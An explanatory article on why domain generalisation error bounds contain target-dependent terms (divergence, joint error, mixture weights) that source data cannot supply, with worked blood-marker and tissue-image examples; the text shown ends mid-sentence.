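# Domain generalisation bounds: why the unseen-domain term cannot be computed without assumptions about the target

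## Risk, domains and the bound for a known target

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of using labelled data from several settings to produce a predictor that works in a new setting, from which the learner has no data. In a standard example from medicine, a developer trains a classifier on tissue images and diagnoses from three hospitals, and a fourth hospital, which supplied no data, uses the classifier. The developer would like to promise the fourth hospital an error rate. There are inequalities in learning theory that resemble such a promise, but they contain quantities that depend on the fourth hospital's own patients.

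A real dataset closely resembles this example. *WILDS* (Koh and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, includes images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained an image network on three of the hospitals. Its accuracy was 96.6% on held-out patches from those hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. The two classes are balanced, so random guessing would score 50%. Koh and colleagues had earlier found a similar drop, from 93.2% to 70.3%, and the second figure had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs.

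### Why ordinary test error deserves trust

A domain is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. Here the input x is a patch of tissue, the label y records whether it contains tumour, and each hospital's distribution gives the frequency of each pair (x, y) among its patients. The three hospitals that supply labelled training data are the source domains, and the fourth is the target domain.

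A classifier h assigns a label to every input, and a loss function measures how bad each prediction is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of h on a domain P, written R_P(h), is its expected loss on P, so with 0-1 loss the risk is the error rate. The learner picks h from a hypothesis class H, such as all linear rules or all settings of the weights in a given network.

The simplest way to choose a member of H is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training data and takes the member with the lowest average loss. ERM ignores which hospital an example came from, but *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study, cites an earlier finding that carefully tuned ERM matches or outperforms prominent methods designed for unseen domains.

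Nobody observes a risk directly. What the developer has is an average loss over a finite sample, and the case for trusting it rests on a fact about averages. Fix a classifier h, draw m examples independently from P, and let R̂(h) be the share that h gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

Pr( |R̂(h) − R_P(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

The probability that a sample's average is far from the true value shrinks exponentially with the sample size, whatever P is. Vadlamani and colleagues held back 33,560 patches from their three training hospitals. For a sample of that size, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by a percentage point or more is at most about 1 in 400.

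This calculation assumes independent patches and a classifier fixed in advance, and neither assumption quite holds. The team used the same patches to choose among versions of the network saved during training. This matters little, since choosing among k candidates multiplies the right-hand side by at most k, and with ten candidates the chance would still be below 1 in 40. A more serious problem is that the whole dataset comes from only 50 slides. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so the sample carries less information than the same number of independent patches would.

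ERM searches all of H, so a guarantee for ERM has to cover every member of the class at once. When H is infinite, a measure of its richness replaces the count k. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes several others. The standard guarantees all assume that the sample comes from the same distribution over which the risk is defined. The average error over patches from the three source hospitals converges to the error rate at those hospitals. A million more patches from them would make that estimate more precise, but Hoeffding's inequality would still not bound the error rate at the fourth hospital.

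### How a new domain can differ

A joint distribution factors into the distribution of the input and the distribution of the label given the input. Either factor can change between hospitals.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the label distribution given the input stays the same. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, give the example of a disease classifier built on patients in clinical studies and meant for the general public. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, use heart-disease data from Budapest and Long Beach. The Long Beach patients differ in age, and a straight line that separates the sick from the healthy in Budapest does so poorly in Long Beach. In tissue images, the shift probably comes from the staining of the slides, which earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues identifies as the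 main source of variation between hospitals in similar datasets. The shift is purely covariate if a patch with a given appearance is equally likely to contain tumour at every hospital and only the mix of appearances differs.

Under posterior drift, the distribution of the label given the input changes. Cai and Wei mention a disease whose incidence in certain groups changes as treatment and prevention improve, so the same patient record later corresponds to a different probability of illness. Their formal definition also requires the distribution of the inputs to stay the same. The broader usage here drops that requirement, because a new hospital may well differ in both distributions.

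How much a learner can do about either change depends on the data it has, which differs between domain adaptation and domain generalisation.

| Data available in training | Domain adaptation | Domain generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source examples | Yes, from one or more domains | Yes, usually from several domains |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Yes | No |
| Labelled target examples | Usually none, sometimes a few | No |
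| In the hospital example | The fourth hospital shares its images, without diagnoses, before training | The fourth hospital's images first appear when the classifier is already in use |

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), distinguishes domain adaptation from domain generalisation by whether target data is available. Both aim for low risk on the target. Koh and colleagues add that benchmarks for domain generalisation typically use training and test domains that resemble each other, in order "to make this problem tractable". This resemblance comes from a choice about which problems to study, not from the definition of domain generalisation.

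### The bound

Suppose for the moment that both distributions are known. Write S for the pooled distribution of the three source hospitals and T for the fourth. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that with two classes and 0-1 loss, every classifier h in H satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term is the source risk, which ERM tries to make small and which held-back source data can estimate.

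The second term is half the HΔH-divergence between the domains:

d(S, T) = 2 × the largest value, over pairs h, h′ in H, of | Pr_S(h ≠ h′) − Pr_T(h ≠ h′) |.

The divergence is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree at the source hospitals and how often they disagree at the target. Its definition does not involve labels. The divergence ranges from 0 to 2. At 2, the second term alone equals 1, and the bound is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

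The third term is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target risks that a single classifier in H can reach:

λ = the smallest value, over h in H, of R_S(h) + R_T(h).

If λ is small, some rule in the class does well at all four hospitals, though the learner may not know which one. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, note that researchers typically assume this term is small and warn against ignoring it. λ can be large because of posterior drift, because the class H is too limited to contain a good rule, or because the target is hard for any classifier. Koh and colleagues give an example of the last case. Software struggles to pick out individual wheat heads where the wheat grows densely, so accuracy would be lower there even without any shift.

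The proof is short, and it explains why the divergence concerns pairs of classifiers. Let h* be the classifier that attains λ.

1. Whenever h errs on a target input, either h* errs there too or the two disagree. So R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + Pr_T(h ≠ h*).
2. The pair h, h* disagrees at different rates on the two domains, but the rates differ by at most ½ d(S, T), because the divergence already takes the worst pair. So Pr_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ Pr_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(S, T).
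3. Whenever h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them errs. So Pr_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Chaining the three inequalities and writing λ for R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) gives the bound.

A simpler measure of the distance between two domains is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any single event. Ben-David and colleagues first prove a bound using this distance, then set it aside, partly because the distance counts differences between hospitals that could never affect a comparison between two classifiers in H.

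### A divergence computed by hand

Suppose the input is a single blood marker with three possible readings, low, middle and high. At the source hospitals, 50% of patients have a low reading, 30% a middle one and 20% a high one. At the target, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The class H contains four threshold rules, which form six pairs. The rules are to flag everyone, flag middle and high readings, flag high readings only, or flag no one.

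| Pair of rules | Readings on which they disagree | Rate at source | Rate at target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone / middle and high | Low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Middle and high / high only | Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High only / no one | High | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Everyone / high only | Low, middle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Middle and high / no one | Middle, high | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone / no one | All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

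The largest gap is 0.3. The divergence is therefore 0.6, and it adds 0.3 to the bound.

Suppose first that, at every hospital, the patients with high readings are ill and nobody else is. This is pure covariate shift. The rule "high only" makes no mistakes anywhere, so λ = 0. Given enough data, ERM will find this rule, and the bound limits its target risk to 0 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, although its actual target risk is 0. The bound is loose for this rule, but it has to hold for every rule in H, and it is exact for the rule "no one", which has a source risk of 0.2 and a target risk of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5.

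Suppose posterior drift occurs too, so that patients with middle readings are also ill at the target hospital. The inputs are unchanged, so the divergence is still 0.6. The source data are also unchanged, so ERM still chooses "high only", with a source risk of 0. But this rule now misclassifies 30% of the target's patients. Only λ changes in the bound, rising from 0 to 0.3, because "high only" errs on the middle readings at the target and "middle and high" errs on them at the source. The bound becomes 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while the true risk is 0.3.

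Some papers state this bound without the ½. Wang and colleagues leave the factor of 2 out of the definition of the divergence and add the whole divergence instead of half, as do Feng and Tian (2024) in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*. This gives the same bound, but a divergence of 0.6 in the convention used here is 0.3 in theirs. Albuquerque and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, also state the bound with the whole divergence. A reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

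### From the example back to the hospitals

The same arithmetic can be reversed for the tumour classifier, whose error was 3.4% on held-back source patches and 32.7% at the worse of the two unseen hospitals. If these figures are close to the true risks, the bound requires ½ d(S, T) + λ to be at least 0.29 for that hospital. The same subtraction gives about 0.18 for the other unseen hospital. This sum can therefore be large, and differ considerably between targets, even when the hospitals share a task and follow nearly the same procedure.

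But the subtraction uses labelled patches from the unseen hospitals. A developer who had those could measure the error rate there directly and would not need a bound. In domain adaptation, the developer at least has unlabelled target inputs and can use them to estimate the divergence. In domain generalisation, the developer has no target sample, labelled or unlabelled, yet two of the three terms on the right-hand side of the bound involve T.

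## Which terms need the unseen domain, and why source data cannot supply them

Ben-David and colleagues' bound compares one source distribution with one target. A developer with data from several source hospitals can measure how much those hospitals differ from each other. Multi-source bounds use this measurement, but they still contain a distance to the target and a term that depends on the target's labels.

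### Deriving the multi-source bound

The source domains are P₁, …, Pₙ, the target is T, and R_i(h) is the risk of a classifier h on P_i. Sicilia and colleagues derive their bound in three steps.

1. Apply the two-domain bound to each source separately. For every i, R_T(h) ≤ R_i(h) + ½ d(P_i, T) + λ_i, where λ_i is the joint error of P_i and T.
2. Choose non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the n inequalities. The left-hand side is still R_T(h), so R_T(h) ≤ Σ w_i R_i(h) + ½ Σ w_i d(P_i, T) + Σ w_i λ_i.
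3. Pick a reference distribution Q and go from each source to the target by way of Q. Since d(P_i, T) ≤ d(P_i, Q) + d(Q, T), the averaged divergence is at most Σ w_i d(P_i, Q) + d(Q, T).

The last step uses the triangle inequality. For any pair of classifiers, the gap between their disagreement rates on P_i and T is at most the gap between P_i and Q plus the gap between Q and T, so the same inequality holds for the largest gaps over all pairs.

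Q has to come from a reference set O. A distribution may belong to O only if its average divergence from the sources, Σ w_i d(P_i, Q), is no larger than the largest divergence between two sources. Every weighted mixture of the sources meets this condition, and so do some distributions that are not mixtures. Taking the member of O closest to the target gives

R_T(h) ≤ Σ w_i R_i(h) + ½ max d(P_i, P_j) + ½ min d(Q, T) + Σ w_i λ_i,

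where the maximum runs over pairs of sources and the minimum over members of O.

The averaged inequality from step 2 is already a valid bound, and step 3 either loosens it or leaves it unchanged. Step 3 is useful because the target then appears in one distance instead of n, alongside a divergence between sources that can be estimated from source data.

Adding a second source hospital to the blood-marker example shows the effect. Suppose the shares of low, middle and high readings are 50%, 30% and 20% at the first source, 40%, 30% and 30% at the second, and 20%, 30% and 50% at the target. Only patients with high readings are ill, and H contains the same four threshold rules, so every λ_i is 0. The divergence from the target is 0.6 for the first source and 0.4 for the second, and the divergence between the two sources is 0.2. The rule that flags no one has a risk of 0.2 at the first source,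 0.3 at the second and 0.5 at the target.

With equal weights, the averaged inequality gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is exactly the target risk. If Q must be a mixture of the sources, the closest choice to the target is the second source itself, and the final bound is 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.55. The wider reference set also includes a population with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, which is not a mixture of the two sources. Its divergence from the target is 0.3, which lowers the bound to 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.5. So a wider reference set can tighten the bound, but finding the member closest to the target requires knowing the target's shares.

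The reference set O also grows as the sources diverge. If two sources have a divergence of 2, the maximum, every distribution meets the condition, so the target belongs to O and the hidden distance is 0. But the bound also includes half the largest divergence between sources, which is then 1 and makes the bound vacuous. If all the sources are identical, that term is 0, and the bound includes the full distance from their shared distribution to the target.

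### The original version and its weights

Sicilia and colleagues adapted their result from *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, where the reference set is the convex hull of the sources, the set of all their weighted mixtures. Let P̄ be the mixture closest to the target and π₁, …, πₙ its weights. The original bound is

R_T(h) ≤ Σ π_i R_i(h) + γ + ε + labelling mismatch.

Here γ is the divergence between P̄ and the target, and ε is the largest divergence between any two sources. Albuquerque and colleagues assume that each domain has a fixed function from inputs to labels. The labelling mismatch is the mean gap between the target's function and the π_i-weighted average of the sources' functions, over the inputs of P̄ or of T, whichever gives the smaller value.

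The proof resembles the one above. It starts from a two-domain bound with a labelling mismatch in place of λ, then uses P̄ to pass from the target to the sources. Albuquerque and colleagues also need a lemma that no two mixtures of the sources are further apart than the two most distant sources. The bound includes both divergences in full rather than halving them. For the rule that flags no one, the second hospital gets all the weight, and the bound is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9.

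Sicilia and colleagues call the weights in their version of the bound "fixed, but arbitrary", so the developer can set them before training, for instance to 1/n each. In the original bound, the weights are those of the mixture closest to the target, so they depend on the target. The survey by Wang and colleagues states this explicitly in a footnote. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restates both bounds with target-dependent weights. Sicilia and colleagues' proof does not require the weights to depend on the target, because the averaging works for any weights fixed in advance.

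The bounds also treat labels differently. The survey states the original bound with the joint error of T and P̄ instead of the labelling mismatch. Sicilia and colleagues average n separate joint errors, and a different classifier may attain each. They point out that neither quantity is always smaller.

### Which terms a developer can compute

| Term | What computing it requires | Can source data supply it? |
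|---|---|---|
| Risk on each source | Labelled source examples | Yes, up to sampling error |
| Largest divergence between two sources | Unlabelled source inputs | Yes, approximately |
| Weights fixed in advance | Nothing | The developer chooses them |
| Weights of the mixture closest to the target | Target inputs | No, but the largest source risk caps the weighted average |
| Distance from the target to the reference set | Target inputs | No |
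| Joint error or labelling mismatch | Target inputs and labels | No |

Albuquerque and colleagues make the same distinction. They designed their training method to reduce the source risks and ε, the terms they could estimate from source data, but it cannot directly reduce γ.

Source data constrain the joint error from below. λ_i cannot be smaller than the lowest risk that any classifier in H reaches on P_i, so if every classifier in H does badly at a source hospital, the joint error between that hospital and any target is large. But the joint error with the target can also be large when H contains a perfect classifier for every source.

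Suppose a classifier has error rates of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 at three source hospitals, and the largest divergence between any two of them is 0.2. The weighted source risk is at most 0.08 for any choice of weights. Half the largest divergence adds 0.1, so the part of Sicilia and colleagues' bound that can be computed from source data is at most 0.18. Half the distance that involves the unseen domain can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total may stay at 0.18 or rise to as much as 1.18, before the joint error is added.

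Reporting 0.18 as an approximate guarantee would be a mistake. The tumour classifier from *WILDS* did much worse at one unseen hospital than at the other, but any figure calculated only from its three source hospitals' data would have been the same for both.

More recent bounds describe the part measurable on the sources in greater detail, but they still include terms that depend on the unseen target. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) separates shifts in class frequencies from shifts in features among the sources. The last term of its bound is a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the target and a mixture of the sources, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance cannot be measured on the sources alone, although the paper presents the bound as linking target performance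 to quantities that can. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives a bound with "in" terms that compare the sources with each other, "out" terms that compare a mixture of the sources with the target, and a joint error.

Wang, Bai and colleagues divide a network's features into three groups: those with the same distribution in every source and every possible target, those with the same distribution in every source but a different one in some target, and those that vary among the sources. Their bound still contains a distance to the target, a labelling mismatch and a constant that depends on how the target's features are distributed. Sorting the features into these groups also requires knowledge of the target. In one of their examples, all the source images show black cats or white dogs, while the target has white cats and black dogs. Colour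 has the same distribution in every source, so source data cannot distinguish it from a feature whose distribution is the same in every possible target too.

### Two worlds with the same source data

A short argument shows that no bound, however it is derived, can avoid the terms that depend on the unseen domain unless the developer assumes something about the target.

Imagine two worlds, A and B, with identical source hospitals. In both worlds, no patient at a source hospital has the input x*, and every patient at the target hospital does. The correct label for x* is 0 in world A and 1 in world B.

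1. The training sample comes from the sources alone, so any given sample has the same probability in A as in B.
2. A deterministic learning algorithm turns a given sample into one classifier, which assigns either 0 or 1 to x*. Its target risk is therefore 1 in one world and 0 in the other.
3. Suppose the developer also calculates a number U from the sample and promises that the target risk is at most U. In each world, the promise may fail with probability at most δ. Because samples have the same probabilities in both worlds, the promise holds for both at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ.
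4. Whenever it holds for both, U is at least as large as the larger of the two risks, which is 1.

With δ = 0.05, U is at least 1 for at least 90% of training samples, so a bound that is reliable in both worlds is vacuous at least that often.

The argument does not depend on the number of examples or source domains, so it applies even to a developer who knows every source distribution exactly. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, make the same point about populations instead of single inputs. If all the observed populations are identical and an unobserved one differs markedly from them, even many observed populations give little reason to expect success on the new one. They add that, without assumptions relating sources to target, source data offer no basis for choosing among the hypotheses that did well on the sources. In the two worlds, for example, source data cannot help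 choose between two classifiers that label every source input correctly and disagree only at x*.

The covariate shift assumption does not help, because both worlds satisfy it, each with a single labelling function that covers the sources and the target. If H contains a perfect classifier for each world, the joint error is also 0 in both. The multi-source bounds remain correct. Two classifiers that agree on every source input and disagree at x* give a divergence of 2 from each source, so the bound is at least 1, as it should be, but the developer does not know that the divergence is 2.

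A target with only one input is artificial, but the argument also works for a target distributed over any set of inputs that never occur at the sources. If all of these inputs are labelled 0 in world A and 1 in world B, a classifier that is right about an input in one world is wrong about it in the other. Its two target risks therefore add up to 1, so the larger is at least ½. The rest of the proof is unchanged. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, U must be at least ½, which is the expected error rate of tossing a coin for each patient.

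When the target's inputs only partly overlap with the sources', the lower bound on U is proportional to the share of target patients whose inputs never occur at the sources. If that share is 30%, the same addition shows that U must be at least 0.15. The share cannot be computed from source data either.

### What "intractable" means here

The survey by Wang and colleagues contrasts the "tractable" source risk with a target risk that is "not accessible". "Inaccessible" describes the hidden terms better than "intractable", which in computer science usually means that an answer exists but takes too long to calculate. The largest divergence between two sources can be intractable in this sense, because finding it requires a search over all pairs of classifiers in H for every pair of sources. Faster computers would help with this search, which Albuquerque and colleagues approximate by training one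 classifier per source to tell that source from the others.

They would not help with the hidden terms, because the data do not identify them. Data identify a quantity if it has the same value in any two worlds that produce the same data with the same probabilities. The table gives four targets compatible with the same source data. It uses the earlier classifier, with source errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08, and assumes that H contains rules that are perfect at every source and can assign either label to x*.

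| Target | Half the distance to the nearest mixture | Joint error with that mixture | Weights of that mixture | Classifier's target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first source | 0 | 0 | All on the first source | 0.05 |
| Identical to the third source | 0 | 0 | All on the third source | 0.08 |
| Inputs of the first source, every label reversed | 0 | 1 | All on the first source | 0.95 |
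| Only the input x* | 1 | 0 | Undetermined, as all mixtures are equally far | 0 or 1 |

Each hidden quantity varies across the rows. Unlimited source data would determine the three source errors exactly but would not rule out any row.

### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

Albuquerque and colleagues similarly argue that "no-free-lunch type" results make it impossible to generalise to every unknown distribution, so one has to assume something about the test domains. In a footnote, they note that for any fixed classifier one can define a distribution on which its risk is high.

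The footnote is correct, but it proves less than the two-worlds argument. In ordinary learning, too, every fixed classifier has some distribution on which its error is high, but this is harmless because a labelled sample from that distribution would reveal the error. The two-worlds argument also shows that the available source sample cannot reveal high error on the unseen domain.

Classical no-free-lunch theorems concern the labelling rule. If any labelling of the inputs is possible, the observed labels give no information about the others, and no learner can guarantee success from a limited sample. The usual remedy is to restrict the hypothesis class, and for a single domain, a finite VC dimension is enough to make learning possible.

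Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove that this remedy is not enough when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. They assume infinitely many inputs, labels without noise, and a class of at least three rules that contains the correct one. However large M is, there is a set of M training inputs from which no learner can recover the correct rule in every case.

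The proof is a counting argument. Given three rules from the class, at least two agree on any input, because there are only two labels. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If M of these inputs make up the training set, both rules in the pair produce the same training labels. The learner therefore gives the same answer whichever of the two rules is correct, and is wrong for at least one of them.

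Recovering the rule exactly is a strict standard, because one wrong input counts as failure. Yang and colleagues relax it in a further theorem, where training examples are drawn at random, a small error is acceptable, and the evaluation distribution gives every input positive probability. They show that for some training distribution covering infinitely many inputs, there is an error level ε above 0 that no learner can reliably get below. For any learner and sample size, some rule in the class leaves the learner with an error above ε with probability at least ½.

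This is still a worst-case result. ε may be tiny, and the proof uses an unhelpful training distribution. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every combination of training and evaluation distributions, but generalising to a particular new hospital may be easy.

Source data can be enough when the training and evaluation data share one labelling rule. If the class is also finite and the training distribution gives every input some probability, then enough data bring the error below any chosen level, whatever the evaluation distribution. This result doesn't apply to a target with reversed labels, however well the training data cover the inputs, because the labelling rule is no longer shared.

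### Are ordinary test points not unseen too?

The proof requires only two worlds that cannot be distinguished using the source data, not an adversary. One of the worlds may well be far-fetched in most cases, but ruling it out requires knowledge from outside the source data. A pathologist, for example, may know from an understanding of staining that a new stain changes the colour of a slide but never the diagnosis. That knowledge could exclude world B, but a bound that relied on it would hold only if it were correct.

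A harder objection is that the same argument seems to rule out trusting the error rate on held-back patches from the source hospitals, even though that error rate deserves trust. Most of those patches never appeared in training either, and one can imagine a world in which their labels are reversed.

Suppose two worlds differ only in the labels within one region of inputs, which has probability p in the source domains and q in the target domain. A given classifier's target risk can differ between these worlds by at most q. A sample of m independent source examples contains no points from the region with probability (1 − p)^m.

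In ordinary testing, p and q are equal. If the region contains 10% of patients, the labels there can change the risk by as much as 0.1, but a sample of 100 labelled examples will miss the region only about once in 38,000 draws. If it contains 0.1% of patients, a sample of 100 will probably miss it, but the labels there can change the risk by at most 0.001. With enough data, any difference large enough to matter will also show up in the sample.

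In a new domain, p and q are no longer linked. At x*, for example, p is 0 and q is 1. Less extreme differences also cause problems. If an appearance occurs in 0.1% of source patients and 50% of target patients, a sample of 100 source patients has about a 90% chance of not including it, although the labels of half the target patients depend on it. More source data helps here if the labels mean the same thing at the target, since only about one in 22,000 samples of 10,000 patients would not include the appearance. A developer can estimate p from the source hospitals, but needs patients from the fourth hospital to estimate q.

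## What changes when the target can be sampled

In domain adaptation, the fourth hospital shares its tissue images before training, but not its diagnoses. The developer can then estimate the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but the joint error λ still depends on the missing diagnoses.

### Estimating the divergence

Finding the pair of classifiers that defines the divergence is equivalent to solving a classification problem where the label is the domain.

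1. Take m source inputs and m target inputs, and mark each with the domain it came from.
2. For every pair of classifiers in H, form a domain classifier that guesses one domain where the pair disagrees and the other domain everywhere else.
3. Find the domain classifier with the lowest sum of two error rates: the share of source inputs it takes for target inputs, and the share of target inputs it takes for source inputs.
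4. The estimated divergence is 2 × (1 − this sum).

In the blood-marker example, 50% of source patients and 20% of target patients have low readings. The best domain classifier predicts "source" for a low reading and "target" for any other. It misclassifies 50% of source patients and 20% of target patients. These error rates add up to 0.7, so the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6, the value found earlier by comparing all six pairs. If the domains are identical, any classifier's two error rates add up to 1, so the divergence is 0.

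A finite sample adds some error. Redko and colleagues give the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true divergence exceeds the estimate by at most

4 √( (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where V is the VC dimension of H. For linear rules on ten measurements per patient, V is 11. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.6, which adds 0.3 to the bound after halving. With a million inputs from each, it adds about 0.04. The guarantee holds for any pair of distributions, but it needs a lot of data to be useful.

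The simpler distance, which compares the probabilities of all possible events, has no such guarantee. When inputs are continuous, two samples almost never share a point, so some event contains all of one sample and none of the other. The measured distance is then at its maximum even if both samples come from the same hospital. Restricting the events to disagreements between members of H avoids this, but the estimate then depends on H. Redko and colleagues show two intermingled samples that a linear classifier fails to separate and a nonlinear one separates fairly well. The richer class gives a larger divergence and also needs a larger allowance for sampling error.

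Computing the estimate exactly is often infeasible. Even among linear rules, finding the one with the fewest errors on an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. In practice, the developer trains a domain classifier with a smoother loss and uses its error rates. This can only understate the estimated divergence, because a better classifier may exist. A low figure may therefore mean that the hospitals are similar or that the training went badly, and a bound calculated from it may be too low.

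### The sample shows x* but not its label

In the two-worlds argument, every unlabelled input sampled from the target is a copy of x*, whose label is 0 in world A and 1 in world B. From this sample, the developer learns that no source patient resembles the target's patients, and can estimate the divergence and see that the bound is vacuous.

With this information, the developer can ask for diagnoses or decline to deploy the classifier. But the combined labelled and unlabelled data still have the same probabilities in both worlds, so the rest of the proof still holds. Any promise that is reliable in both worlds must still allow for an error rate of 1.

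λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs either. In the earlier example, the target hospital has the same inputs as the first source, but every label is reversed. Its estimated divergence approaches 0 as the samples grow, and the developer cannot use the data to distinguish it from an exact copy of the first source, although λ is 1 for this hospital and 0 for the copy. The developer therefore has to assume that λ is small in domain adaptation too.

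### Why covariate shift does not close the gap

The covariate shift assumption rules out reversed labels, but it cannot replace the assumption about λ, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They also proved that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough without a small divergence. In both cases, for every learning algorithm and any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, there are distributions that satisfy the assumptions but on which the algorithm's target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½.

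The two worlds already prove the result about covariate shift and small λ, for any class with suitable rules. Any deterministic algorithm has a target error of 1 with probability at least ½ in at least one of them.

One of the paper's examples for covariate shift and small divergence interleaves the source and target inputs. In a version adapted to the blood marker, readings run from 1 to 200. Source patients are all healthy and have only odd readings, each equally common. Target patients have only even readings, each equally common, and are all healthy in one world and all ill in the other. H contains the rules that flag every reading at or above some cut-off, including the rule that flags no one.

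- Covariate shift holds in both worlds. No reading occurs in both domains, so a single labelling function can cover them.
- The divergence is small. Two threshold rules disagree on a run of consecutive readings, and the numbers of odd and even readings in such a run differ by at most one. Each reading has probability 0.01 in its domain, so the largest gap is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.02. A finer scale would make it smaller still.
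- The training data have the same distribution in both worlds. They consist of healthy patients with odd readings and unlabelled patients with even readings.
- Any classifier's target error in one world and its target error in the other add up to 1. At least one of them is therefore ½ or more.

The rule that flags no one makes no mistakes at the source, but if the target patients are ill, it is wrong about all of them. The best joint rule in that case flags only the reading 200, so λ is 0.99, and the bound for flagging no one is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, which matches the actual target error. But a developer who saw only the small divergence and assumed λ was also small would have expected a good classifier.

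The paper answers the objection that the two hospitals have no readings in common by giving every target reading a very small probability at the source, which barely changes the calculation. With enough source data, the developer would then see labelled patients with even readings, and under covariate shift those labels would show which world it was. The amount of data needed depends on the number of possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the required total sample size grows without limit as the set of inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related and with a small class that contains a perfect rule for the target. There are so many possible images that the same one will almost never appear in two samples.

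A doctor would also dismiss the example because health does not alternate with every step of a blood marker. That is a good reason, but it relies on medical knowledge about how smoothly the risk of illness varies, which the covariate shift assumption does not include.

These theorems concern the worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao) instead treats the true labelling rule as random and measures how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen both samples. It proves that this uncertainty, expressed as an entropy, gives a lower bound on any learner's risk. If worlds A and B are equally likely, the label of x* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no algorithm can have an expected error below ½. If world A has a probability of 99%, always answering 0 has an expected error of 1%. The improvement comes entirely from the probabilities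 assigned to the worlds, which the developer has to justify in some other way.

### When unlabelled inputs help

Unlabelled inputs are most useful when covariate shift holds and every kind of target patient also occurs at the source. The developer can then weight each source patient by the frequency of that patient's input at the target divided by its frequency at the source. In the original blood-marker example, low readings get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, middle readings 1 and high readings 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If only patients with high readings are ill, the rule that flags no one has a source risk of 0.2. Its weighted risk is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which equals its target risk.

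The target sample can also show which imperfect rule to use. In a one-dimensional version of a case described by Redko and colleagues, patients with low or high readings are ill, patients with middle readings are healthy, and the source has equal numbers of each. The target has either low and middle readings or middle and high readings, in equal parts. H contains only rules with a single cut-off, in either direction. No such rule is right about all three groups, but each possible target has one that makes no mistakes. Without target data, a developer cannot tell which rule to use, and any rule in H has an error of at least ½ on one of the two targets. A few unlabelled target readings would almost certainly show which rule to pick.

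But weighting can also do harm, as another example from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows. Suppose source readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and patients are healthy between 70 and 90 and ill otherwise. Each rule flags all readings below some cut-off. Without weights, the best cut-off is 70, which misses only the patients above 90, who make up 10% of the source. If all target patients have readings above 90, weighting discards all other source patients and moves the cut-off to 100. This lowers the target error from 1 to 0 if the target patients are ill, like source patients in that range. But with the same training data, it raises the error from 0 to 1 if posterior drift means that target patients with these readings are healthy.

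### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may want only the classifier's error rate at the fourth hospital, not the divergence. Some methods try to estimate this rate from unlabelled target inputs. One uses the confidence score that the classifier attaches to each prediction. On held-back source data, the developer finds the threshold at which the share of inputs with higher confidence equals the share classified correctly. The share of target inputs above that threshold then estimates the target accuracy. The method assumes that the two shares are also equal on the target at the same threshold.

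A more cautious method looks for a bad case. Assume covariate shift with labels that contain no noise, and write f for the shared labelling rule. The increase in the classifier's error between the domains is then

R_T(h) − R_S(h) = Pr_T(h ≠ f) − Pr_S(h ≠ f).

The developer does not know f, but can train a second classifier h′ to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs as much as possible. If f does not produce a larger difference than h′ does, then

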